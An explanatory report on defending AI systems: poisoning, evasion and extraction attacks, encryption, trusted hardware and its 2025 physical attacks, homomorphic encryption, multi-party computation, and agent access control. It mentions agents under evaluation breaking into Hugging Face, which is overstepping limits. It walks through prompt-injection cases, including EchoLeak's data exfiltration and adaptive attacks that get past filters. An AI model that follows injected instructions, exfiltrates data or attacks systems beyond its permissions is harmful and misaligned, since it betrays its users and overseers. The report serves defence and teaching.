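# Automated defences for AI systems: protecting training data and models, and the limits of AI-driven threat response

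## What automated defences protect, and from which attacks

An AI system built with machine learning starts as a program with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers run examples, called training data, through the program and adjust the weights until its outputs fit the examples. They then either publish the weights or keep them on their own servers and sell access through an interface, where customers send questions and receive answers. Attackers have reasons to interfere at every step, whether to steal the model, corrupt it, or turn it against the people who rely on it.

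Automated defences protect against attackers without a person deciding each case. Examples include software that encrypts every stored file and a program that reads a company's activity logs and locks an account when the pattern of use looks wrong. Some of these defences use AI, though encryption, one of the strongest, does not.

Training data may contain medical records or licensed text, and it shapes how the model behaves, so both its secrecy and its accuracy matter. It is also hard to guard, because usually no single organisation controls all the data behind a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which others build (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2025). Weights matter because whoever holds them can run the model and can retrain it to drop the refusals its developer built in. The served model, the running copy that answers customers, is exposed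 to anyone with an account. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give people and programs access to everything else. The infrastructure supporting all of this includes servers, networks, storage and much third-party code.

*Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, an EU training text, sets out three properties that security specialists use to describe harm to these assets. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, so a thief who copies a model's weights breaches it. Integrity means that nobody has altered the information, maliciously or by accident. Tampering with the data a hospital uses to plan treatment breaches integrity. Availability means that authorised users can reach a system when they need it, which an attacker can prevent by feeding a model inputs that tie up its processors. For machine learning, Vassilev's group writes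 "privacy" instead of the usual "confidentiality". For models that generate text or images, it also adds misuse as an attacker's goal, which means getting around the restrictions on what the model may produce.

### AI as target, tool and attacker

People use the phrase "AI threat" for three different situations. In the first, an AI system is the target, as when someone corrupts the training data of a spam filter. In the second, a person uses AI to attack, for example by having a language model write phishing emails, and the victim may not own any AI. In the third, the attacker is an AI agent, a program that lets a language model act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent can attack without being asked to, as happened in July 2026, when agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

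The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws part of this distinction in a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, open for comment until January 2026. The draft separates securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting AI-enabled attacks. None of those headings mentions agents as attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) does include them. In it, more than 20 leaders and experts ranked work on AI security, and the study of "AI self-attacks", in which an AI system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it, came fifth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell security testing or agent monitoring, which is relevant to a ranking of where money should go. They disclose this, and the research institute RAND had independent reviewers look for its influence.

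A defence against one kind of threat may do nothing against another. Cleaning a model's training data will not stop a phishing email that a different model wrote. If a bank patches its web server faster because AI helps criminals find flaws, its own fraud-detection model is no better protected against tampering. Neither measure restrains an agent that already works inside the network with valid credentials, and a login page won't either, because it treats the agent as an insider. An attack on an AI system can also become an attack by that system, as when an agent reads instructions that an attacker planted on a web page and then copies files out of the company.

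### The attacks on data and models

*Data poisoning* means putting chosen examples into training data to change what the model learns. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift Gmail's spam classifier so that later malicious messages would get through. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, and poisoning is a common way to plant one. In 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and relabelled those pictures as a chosen class. The classifier then put any picture with the patch into that class. An ordinary accuracy test may miss a backdoor because the model can behave normally when the trigger is absent.

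In an *evasion* attack, the attacker alters an input to the finished model, rather than its training, so that the model gets it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of printed eyeglass frames that caused face-recognition systems to miss the wearer or identify them as someone else.

Other attacks extract information from a model. *Training-data extraction* recovers training examples from the model's outputs or weights. For example, if a language model has memorised a passage containing someone's phone number, a user who types the opening words can get the model to continue the passage and reveal the number. *Membership inference* infers whether a given record was in the training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they were trained on, so in a simple version the attacker checks whether the model's error on the record falls below a threshold. If the training set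 came from patients with one rare disease, confirming that someone's record was included can harm them by revealing their diagnosis.

*Model copying* is training a second model on the answers of a first, as when a company puts many questions to a rival's chatbot and trains its own on the replies. Researchers often call this model extraction, but the NIST taxonomy uses that term for recovering details of a model's architecture or parameters. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) uses it for replicating a model through a limited number of queries, which is closer to copying.

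*Prompt injection* works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. For example, an attacker can hide a sentence in an email telling the reader to forward the inbox to an outside address. An assistant that summarises the user's mail also processes that sentence and may act on it. Many researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because a third party writes the instruction. A user's own attempt to get a model past its restrictions is usually called a jailbreak.

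One of these attacks can make another easier or harder. Wang and Luan cite experiments in which poisoning made a model more vulnerable to membership inference, and others in which a backdoor made later copying less effective. An attacker who successfully copies a model can practise evasion on the copy without the owner seeing.

Even for a single asset, one defence rarely covers every attack. Training on encrypted data keeps the records hidden during training, but the finished model may still reveal some of them in its answers. Differential privacy, a mathematical bound on how much one record can change a computation's output, addresses that leak. It offers no guarantee against model copying, because anyone who can query the model can still try to reproduce its abilities. Judging a defence therefore requires a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. It should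 distinguish, for example, between an attacker who can edit the training data, one who can only send queries, and one who has read the model's weights.

### Prevention, detection and response

Most defences for AI systems prevent attacks, detect them or respond to them. If someone steals an engineer's password, for example, prevention is a rule that already bars the engineer's account from reading the model's weights. Detection is an alarm that goes off when the account starts copying files at three in the morning. Response is cutting off the account, whether a person or a program does it. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* divides controls more finely into six types, including decoy systems that lure attackers away and recovery measures for after an attack.

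How much a response can repair depends on what the attacker has damaged. An operator can restore a tampered dataset if a clean backup exists, and can restart a server that went down, but cannot make a model's weights secret again once an attacker has copied them. To protect confidentiality, operators have to detect the attack before the copy is complete, and they must rely mostly on prevention.

Detecting an attack can be as hard as withstanding it. Tramèr has shown this for evasion attacks, where building a detector for manipulated inputs is equivalent to building a classifier that withstands them, which remains an unsolved problem.

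Defenders stack several measures so that an attack that gets past one still faces another. If two filters each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, together they would miss one in a hundred. If both rely on similar language models, however, the same wording may fool both, and the pair could miss nearly as many attacks as one filter alone. Vassilev and colleagues warn of such correlated failures between a language model and the models that monitor it.

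### Proofs, bounds and success rates

Defenders can have very different reasons to trust a measure. Encryption offers a proof of security under stated assumptions. The typical proof shows that anyone who could read the message without the key could also break a well-studied cipher or solve a mathematical problem, and nobody knows how to do either in a practical amount of time. The NIST taxonomy describes such guarantees as information-theoretic, but this overstates the security of everyday encryption, because a strictly information-theoretic guarantee would hold even against unlimited computing power. The proof covers every attack within its assumptions, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it does not cover theft of the key.

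Differential privacy provides a statistical bound. In the pure form of the definition, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number that the developer picks. An attacker who starts with even odds that a record was in the training data can therefore never become more certain of it than

e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

With ε = 1 that ceiling is about 73%. With ε = 10 it is above 99.99%. The bound holds against every attacker, but at ε = 10 it rules out almost nothing. Developers still often choose large values of ε because small ones make the model less accurate.

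Most defences for machine learning come with no proof or bound. Instead, researchers measure a success rate by trying a set of attacks and counting how many the defence stops. If a filter blocks 99% of 1,000 test injections, that is evidence about those 1,000, but an attacker can keep trying. Even an attacker who learned nothing from failure and had an independent 1% chance of success each time would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts.

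Real attackers learn from the defences they face. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. The attacker studies what the filter blocks, searches for inputs that it lets through, and reuses whatever works. Such an attacker can succeed more often than the 1% failure rate from the test suggests, because the test set contained only earlier attacks. Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past 13 published defences against evasion, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that such attacks also bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

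Defences with measured success rates are still useful because many attackers use simple methods. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 evasive ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in the research literature. A success rate is a fair guide to how a defence will perform against such attackers. It is not very informative about a capable and patient attacker unless the researchers who built the defence also tried seriously to break it, and many evaluations fall short because this takes so much time and effort.

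The table lists the main defences, the assets they protect, the attacks they address, and a gap each one leaves. Confidential computing runs programs inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a processor designed to stop the machine's owner from reading its memory. Adversarial training adds evasive inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data.

| Defence | Asset | Attack it addresses | What it leaves open |
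|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of stored and transmitted files | Training data, weights | Theft of files, interception | Theft of the key |
| Confidential computing | Training data and weights in use | Reading of memory by an intruder or the machine's operator | Leaks through the model's answers |
| Access control with minimal permissions | Credentials, weights, infrastructure | Use of stolen credentials, hijacked agents | Abuse of permissions that the task does need |
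| Differential privacy | Training data | Membership inference, training-data extraction | Model copying |
| Checks on the origin and content of data | Training data | Data poisoning, backdoors | Poison that resembles ordinary data |
| Adversarial training | Served model | Evasion | Alterations unlike those in training |
| Query limits and query monitoring | Served model | Model copying | Well-resourced attackers, theft of the weights file |
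| Filters on inputs and outputs | Served model | Prompt injection, jailbreaks | Adaptive attacks |
| Automated analysis of logs | Infrastructure, credentials | Intrusion | Intruders whose activity looks normal |
| Automated response | Infrastructure, credentials | Intrusion in progress | Files that the intruder has already copied |

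## Encrypting data and models at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption turns data into ciphertext, which looks random to anyone without the key. Data at rest sits on a disk or in a backup, data in transit moves across a network, and data in use sits in a computer's memory while a program works on it. Organisations routinely encrypt data at rest and in transit. Data in use is harder to protect, and AI systems are especially exposed because a model's weights and its users' questions must be in memory whenever it produces an answer.

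### Files and network traffic

A thief who steals an encrypted disk or backup is unlikely to be able to read it, as long as the key is stored elsewhere. TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, protects data in transit by having two computers agree on a temporary key and encrypt everything they send each other. For an AI developer, these measures cover training data on storage servers, model weights being copied between data centres, and questions customers send to the model.

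Encryption at rest and in transit is well established, partly because it takes little computing time. Modern processors have dedicated circuits for AES, the standard cipher. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured about 13.9 gigabytes a second on a single processor core. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so encrypting it at that speed would take about ten seconds.

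A server cannot normally compute on encrypted data. To answer a question, a language model multiplies numbers that represent the question by its weights, and multiplying two AES ciphertexts gives a meaningless result. The server therefore decrypts the weights and the question into memory first. Asad and Grunseid point out that anyone with enough control over the machine can read them there. That includes anyone who controls the operating system or the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) and anyone with physical access to the hardware.

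Engineers have three main ways to protect data in use. A trusted execution environment (TEE) decrypts data only inside protected hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Secure multi-party computation splits the data among several servers so that none of them holds it.

### Trusted execution environments

Intel's SGX isolates part of a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine. In each case, the processor encrypts the protected memory with a key that the hypervisor and host operating system never hold, so an administrator who copies that memory gets ciphertext.

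*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, lists what a customer still has to trust, including AMD, the customer's own program, and the company that houses the machine, which must not tamper with the circuits. The customer does not have to trust the hypervisor or the cloud's network and storage. Data that leaves the protected memory still needs TLS and disk encryption.

A customer on the other side of the world also needs evidence that the remote machine really has this protection. Attestation provides it, and the customer can make the decryption key depend on the result:

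1. The customer sends the machine a fresh random number.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loaded at launch. It signs the fingerprint and the random number with a key that traces back to the chip maker.
3. The customer checks that the signature is genuine, that the fingerprint matches approved software, and that the random number is the one just sent, which rules out a replay of an old report.
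4. If all three checks pass, the customer's key server releases the key that decrypts the weights or the data.

A successful attestation check shows which software started and where, but not the quality of that software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes using attestation when a public agency scores grant applications with a language model. An auditor could confirm that the agency scored an unaltered application with the declared model and scoring rules, but not that the score was fair. The model and rules would stay secret from applicants.

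Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so protecting the main processor's memory is not enough. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can start in a confidential mode that extends the protected area to the GPU. The hardware then encrypts the link between the main processor and the GPU and, on machines with several GPUs, the links between them. The GPU produces its own attestation report and releases the session keys for confidential mode only after the whole chain of reports has been verified.

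The performance lost to this protection depends heavily on how well the operator configures the software. Asad and Grunseid compared runs with and without confidential mode on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. With tuned software, a 229-billion-parameter model lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. The loss was 30 to 40% with standard software settings, and 10 to 13% for training on eight GPUs.

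They traced the slowdown to communication, since the arithmetic ran at almost full speed. Each command from the main processor to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 normally. In a simulated step of text generation with about 181 commands, sending them one at a time made the step take 2.4 times as long as without confidential mode. When the program recorded the commands in advance and sent them as a bundle, the step took only 4% longer. Both authors work at Confidential.ai, and the outside support they cite for the low figure comes from NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs. They also assumed the hardware was secure and measured only the slowdown.

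Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found a larger slowdown on older hardware in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, which tested a single H100 GPU in a public cloud. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 15% for Mistral-7B (7 billion parameters) and by 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B (30 billion). (The paper prints 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the gap by the lower, confidential figure.) The first word of an answer took 22% and 28% longer to arrive, respectively. The larger model also reached its maximum capacity with fewer simultaneous requests, so a test under light load could mislead an operator about how many GPUs to buy. The paper suggests reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity as a starting point.

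*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), by contrast, reports a loss of only 4 to 8% on H100 GPUs, which shrank as the server handled more requests together or longer inputs. On Intel processors without a GPU, protection reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased delay by less than 20% for Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that batch and input size had the same effect with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200 GPU. The tests used different models, software and traffic, which probably explains much of the spread in results. In most of them, an operator loses between a few per cent and a fifth of capacity, which is acceptable for many services that handle sensitive data.

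### The 2025 attacks on trusted hardware

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on TEEs: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three require someone to open the server and insert a small device between a memory module and its slot. According to The Hacker News (2025), the Battering RAM device costs about $50 and behaves normally during the machine's start-up checks before it turns malicious. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that hobbyists could assemble the equipment, mostly second-hand, for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of a comparable set-up at around $170,000.

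The attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same memory address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Someone who watches the encrypted traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and work out some of the secrets without the key. Earlier Intel chips for personal computers did not have this weakness. Chuang's group attribute the change to a wish to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption on existing chips with an update, so the weakness will last as long as those chips remain in service.

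In all three attacks, the researchers broke confidentiality by obtaining secrets from protected memory. Battering RAM also broke integrity by letting an attacker corrupt protected memory or replay old contents. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server, which allowed them to sign reports for other computers that had no protection. They then ran GPU workloads outside any TEE while passing NVIDIA's attestation. A key server that relied on such a report would release the customer's decryption key to the attacker.

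The chip makers replied that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. Intel pointed to its 2021 paper, which had placed them outside the protection its memory encryption offers. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM, but it recommended an integrity feature on newer processors that gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its notice about the later attack. AMD planned no fix for Battering RAM, according to its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), or for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

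The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, rejects this defence, arguing that such hardware is supposed to withstand physical access. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* argues instead that the attacks confirm the decision to leave physical tampering out of the threat model. It also describes an awkward feature of that model. The company that runs the hypervisor usually owns the hardware too, so the customer has to trust the company as the hardware's owner while distrusting it as the hypervisor's operator.

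The makers are right about what they promise in their documents, but Schneier's complaint fits how many people use the technology. Chuang's group found services that had adopted TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the machine's operator, and for them the attacks are serious. The attacks matter less to a customer of a well-guarded data centre who worries about remote intruders or other tenants. Some services now check where a machine is located or accept only processors known to be in secure buildings. This helps, but the services must again trust the people who run the building.

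Some attacks on TEEs can be carried out using only software. Tom's Hardware describes one called Fabricked, which gives a malicious cloud host full access to memory protected by SEV-SNP and lets it forge attestation reports. AMD treats the flaw as its responsibility and announces fixes in its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* notice. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports another, which extracted the root secret behind attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Hosts may also be able to infer private data from the pattern of memory accesses without decrypting anything. Intel says in its *TDXRay* (2026) notice that programmers can counter this by following its guidance for software inside the TEE. A customer who relies on a TEE therefore has to keep up with security updates and may have to write the protected program to guard against such leaks.

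### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a customer use a server without trusting its hardware with the data. The customer encrypts a question and sends it to the server, which computes on the ciphertext and returns an encrypted answer that only the customer can decrypt. For example, a server that receives encryptions of 3 and 5 can produce an encryption of 8 by adding them, or of 15 by multiplying them, without learning any of these numbers.

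*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme called CKKS, in which one ciphertext holds a long list of numbers. The server can add two lists, multiply them position by position, or shift the numbers along a list. A language model mostly multiplies large grids of numbers, and a programmer can build that multiplication from these operations. The results are approximate, but neural networks tolerate small errors.

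A language model also needs exponentials, divisions and inverse square roots, which CKKS cannot compute directly. Programmers replace them with polynomials, since evaluating a polynomial takes only additions and multiplications. A polynomial imitates a function well only over a limited range of inputs, and covering a wider range takes a higher degree (the highest power in the polynomial), which means more work. Fan's group give a bound for functions of a given smoothness. A polynomial of degree d is sufficient if

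d ≥ h (C/τ)^(1/s),

where h is half the width of the range, τ is the largest error the programmer will accept, and C and s depend on how smooth the function is. Doubling the range therefore doubles the degree that the bound calls for. Language models occasionally produce internal values far larger than the rest, which stretch the range for every input. To limit this, developers can transform the weights in advance so that large values spread over many positions.

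The method is slow partly because ciphertexts are large and the arithmetic on them uses very large numbers. *Cachemir* (2026), another system for encrypted text generation, works with a 1,763-bit modulus, whereas GPUs commonly run ordinary models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Each multiplication also leaves less room for further computation on a ciphertext, so the server must eventually refresh it in a slow operation called bootstrapping. In Fan's test, bootstrapping took 2.3 of the 11.1 seconds needed for one typical layer, and the model has 32 layers.

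The full computation for a 128-token input (a token is a word or part of one) took 366.4 seconds on one H100 GPU with Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, so the customer would wait over six minutes before being able to decrypt the first token of an answer. At the rate Wang and colleagues measured in confidential mode, an H100 running the similarly sized Mistral-7B would generate about 450,000 tokens in that time, spread over many requests. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ. Replacing exact functions with polynomials had little effect on quality in Fan's unencrypted test. The corresponding figure for the encrypted run is blank in the preprint, so its accuracy over longer texts is unknown.

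The method is nevertheless improving quickly. Fan's system was 4.5 times as fast as an earlier design that the group adapted to the same model and GPU. The same paper cites a faster system, which processed a 4,096-token input with Llama-2-7B in 85 seconds on eight consumer GPUs but encrypted only the last 128 tokens. *TurboFHE* (2026) automates the division of encrypted computations among several GPUs. Even so, Bicakci judges the method impractical by several orders of magnitude for models of this type and leaves it out of the near-term design for grant evaluation.

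Fan's system also leaves the model's weights unencrypted on the server, so it does not protect the model of a developer who rents someone else's machines. The design assumes that the server will run the computation faithfully, though it may try to learn what it can. A server that runs a different computation could return a wrong answer.

### Secure multi-party computation

Multi-party computation gives each of several servers a piece of the data that reveals nothing on its own. In the simplest version, additive secret sharing, the pieces add up to the secret, as *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) explains. Suppose one hospital has 40 patients with a certain disease and another has 25, and they want to know how many they have in total without revealing their own counts. They calculate modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of any sum.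 Each hospital picks a random number from 0 to 99 as one share and chooses the other so that the two add up to its count.

| | Server A | Server B | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital's shares | 73 | 67 | 40 |
| Second hospital's shares | 58 | 67 | 25 |
| Each server's total | 31 | 34 | 65 |

Server A adds 73 and 58 to get 131, which becomes 31. Server B adds 67 and 67 to get 134, which becomes 34. (Its two shares are equal by coincidence.) Adding the two totals gives 65, the correct number of patients, although neither server received the hospitals' counts of 40 and 25. The share 73 alone reveals nothing about the first hospital's count, because every count from 0 to 99 remains equally possible.

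Multiplying two secrets is harder. If server A holds the shares a₁ and b₁ and server B holds a₂ and b₂, the product is

(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) = a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂.

Server A can compute a₁b₁ and server B can compute a₂b₂, but the two middle terms combine shares from both, so the servers have to exchange disguised messages to compute them without revealing the shares. When both the weights and the question are secret, a language model needs a vast number of these multiplications, plus other functions that require still more messages. Unlike Fan's homomorphic system, though, this method can keep the weights secret as well as the question.

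The protection disappears if the servers collude, since adding 73 and 67 reveals the first hospital's count. *Beyond Latency* (2026) notes that the servers' independence is hard to guarantee when one provider runs them all in the same place, so it treats long-distance connections as the realistic case. In its tests, a message and its reply took 70 milliseconds over a long distance and 0.02 milliseconds within a local network. A thousand rounds of messages would therefore take 70 seconds over a long distance and 0.02 seconds locally, excluding computation.

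This burden makes current systems slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites earlier results of about five minutes per token for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-7B with one system, and about eight minutes per token on ordinary processors with another. Two further systems exchanged roughly 60 and 285 gigabytes of data. Network delays are only part of the problem. *Federated Inference* (2026) excluded them and tested very small neural networks on ordinary processors, yet going from two parties to five still raised the response time from under a second to several seconds.

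Some newer designs shift work to a preparation phase, in which the parties receive random key material before the question arrives. *FuseFSS* (2026), which gives each of two servers its own recent NVIDIA workstation GPU, reports the overhead of this phase separately. A buyer should check for this figure, because a response time that excludes preparation can make a system look much more efficient than it is. For now, multi-party computation suits small calculations such as the hospitals' total far better than conversations with a large model.

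### Stolen credentials and leaking models

Encryption can work as designed and an attacker can still get the data. If someone steals the login of an engineer who is allowed to read a company's training data, the storage server decrypts the files for the thief, and TLS protects the download from eavesdroppers. A TEE adds little protection if the program inside accepts the same login. With homomorphic encryption, a thief who also takes the customer's secret key can decrypt the answers. In multi-party computation, someone who logs in as the authorised recipient can collect all the shares of the result. Stopping such a thief requires access control, meaning limits on who may use a key or open a decrypted file.

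Encryption does not stop a model from revealing training data it has memorised, even if nobody steals anything. A hospital can train a language model on patient records inside a TEE, keep the records encrypted everywhere else, and still leak a phone number that the model has memorised. If the model includes the number in a reply, the server encrypts the reply and the user's device decrypts it as intended, so the user can read the number. Preventing this leak requires changing what the model learns or filtering its answers.

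Homomorphic encryption can make such leaks harder to stop. Many providers run filters that block private or dangerous material, but in Fan's design the server cannot read the question or the answer. A filter would have to work on ciphertext, which would take more computation, or run on the customer's device, where a dishonest customer could switch it off. A provider using a TEE can run the filter inside it, alongside the model, and customers can use attestation to check which filter is running.

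## Access control for people, services and AI agents

Access control has to stop the thieves that encryption cannot, such as someone with a stolen login. Its first part, authentication, establishes who is making a request, for example by checking a password and a code from the person's phone. Its second part, authorisation, determines what that person may do. Even after an engineer logs in correctly, the server should refuse to give her a model's weights if her work doesn't require them.

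Least privilege means giving each person, service or agent only the permissions its task needs. If an engineer can access only test results, an attacker who steals that engineer's password can't use it to reach anything else.

### Limiting what a stolen login can do

Short-lived credentials expire soon after they are issued, so a thief who finds a fifteen-minute key in an old log file the next day cannot use it. A thief can still use the key before it expires. Separation of duties splits a sensitive action between people, such as by requiring one engineer to request a copy of the weights and another to approve it. This makes theft harder for dishonest insiders, unless they work together or the approver accepts every request. Segmentation divides a network into zones with guarded connections between them, so an intruder in the customer-support system cannot go directly to the training servers.

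Programs use identities called service accounts to log in to other systems. A nightly backup job, for example, might use one to read every training file. Nobody is there to enter a code from a phone, so the program typically relies on a stored key or certificate. Administrators may leave such a key unchanged for years and give it broad permissions because they worry that a change will break the job. Anyone who steals the key can read everything the backup job can.

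Agents are harder to restrict than backup jobs. A backup job runs the same code every night, so an administrator can list the files it needs. An agent chooses its steps as it works, and different plans for the same task need different permissions. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an assistant that has to write a report from company records. It could process a few approved records locally, or send a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. Giving the agent exactly the permissions that the outside service requires would satisfy a narrow reading of least privilege, but the task never needed them. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to look for a plan π that does the job well enough and satisfies

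A(π) ⊆ G,

where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G is the set the user has already granted. If no such plan exists, the agent can ask for more.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published advice on AI agents, drawing on a longer report written with its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC recommends minimum access for the shortest possible time, temporary credentials, and small pilots with clearly defined tasks. Before deploying an agent, an organisation should also decide who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it. The same advice applies to agents that respond to attacks, which may need the power to lock accounts.

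Even short-lived, narrow credentials can add up to too much authority. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the purchase to two others, each with permission to buy one item, and together they buy two. Preventing this requires a shared record in which an agent reserves the item before buying it. Revoking a credential doesn't cancel a purchase request the shop has already received or recall information the agent has already sent.

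### The confused deputy

Least privilege doesn't help when a program uses a permission it needs on behalf of someone who shouldn't have it. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which translated users' code into runnable programs, kept usage statistics in a system directory and had permission to write to any file there. Users could also choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

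The compiler had some authority of its own and some from the user, and it could not indicate which it was using for a given file. The system's developers first added a command that let a program choose between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of typing its name. A user who had no capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

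AI agents are open to the same abuse. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, calls them "confusable deputies". For example, a prompt injection in an email could get an assistant to forward its user's inbox to a stranger. The mail server's permission check would work correctly and still allow this, because the assistant has a valid login and permission to send mail.

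Narrower permissions help only if their limits reach the server intact. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system converts this into a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail server can then verify the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob.

In 2025, a flaw called EchoLeak showed that such an attack could work against a widely used product. The attacker only had to email someone whose company used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to the company's messages and documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions in it, collected other internal data, and encoded it in an outgoing request the attacker could observe. The victim didn't have to click on anything. The case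 study *EchoLeak* (2025) calls this the first real-world exploit of this kind against a language-model product. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Researchers discovered the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it and reported no known use against customers.

Filters that search incoming text for instructions are a weak defence against attackers who adapt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter called PIGuard on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. The filter stopped every attack from a fixed test set, but 28% succeeded after an automated attacker had revised the wording a few times. The rate was 54% when users left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list, and 17% when they specified the action fully. An item that an attacker adds to a to-do list can look ordinary,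 which leaves a filter little to detect.

### Information-flow control

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and who may read it, and restricts what the agent can do with it, so it doesn't depend on recognising malicious text. The idea is older than language models. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally connects it to Hardy's confused deputy problem.

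Microsoft researchers built a system of this type called FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. FIDES attaches two labels to each piece of data. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two documents, only people on both lists may read the result:

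{Ana, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}.

A policy engine, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, checks these labels before the agent uses a tool. One rule allows actions with consequences, such as sending mail, only if the decision to take them is based on trusted data. Another allows the agent to send information only to people allowed to read it. The second rule can't stop an injected instruction from influencing the agent, but it limits where the information can go.

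These labels would block much of an ordinary agent's useful work. Once the agent reads one email from outside, everything in its conversation counts as untrusted, and it can no longer send mail. FIDES therefore separates planning from reading, an idea the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One language model plans and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools.

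Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise the top three emails in her inbox and send the summary to a colleague. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. FIDES can handle the request as follows:

1. The planning model reads the user's request, which counts as trusted, and calls the tool that fetches the emails.
2. FIDES labels their text as untrusted and stores it in a variable. The planning model sees only the variable's name.
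3. The planning model tells the quarantined model to summarise whatever is in the variable. FIDES stores the summary in a new variable, also labelled untrusted.
4. The planning model asks to send the summary to the colleague, again using only the variable's name. The policy engine confirms that the choice of tool and recipient came from trusted data and allows the message.

The quarantined model reads the malicious instruction but cannot forward anything. The instruction can still spoil the summary, for example by making it blank. If the planning model opened the emails itself, its conversation would become untrusted and the policy engine would block the message.

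The rule about readers could block this request even without an attack. Costa and colleagues suggest inferring who may read an email from its sender and recipients. A colleague who wasn't on all three emails could then not receive the summary, even though the user asked to send it. A company can drop the reader rule and keep the one about trusted decisions if it assumes that a user who asks to share something means to.

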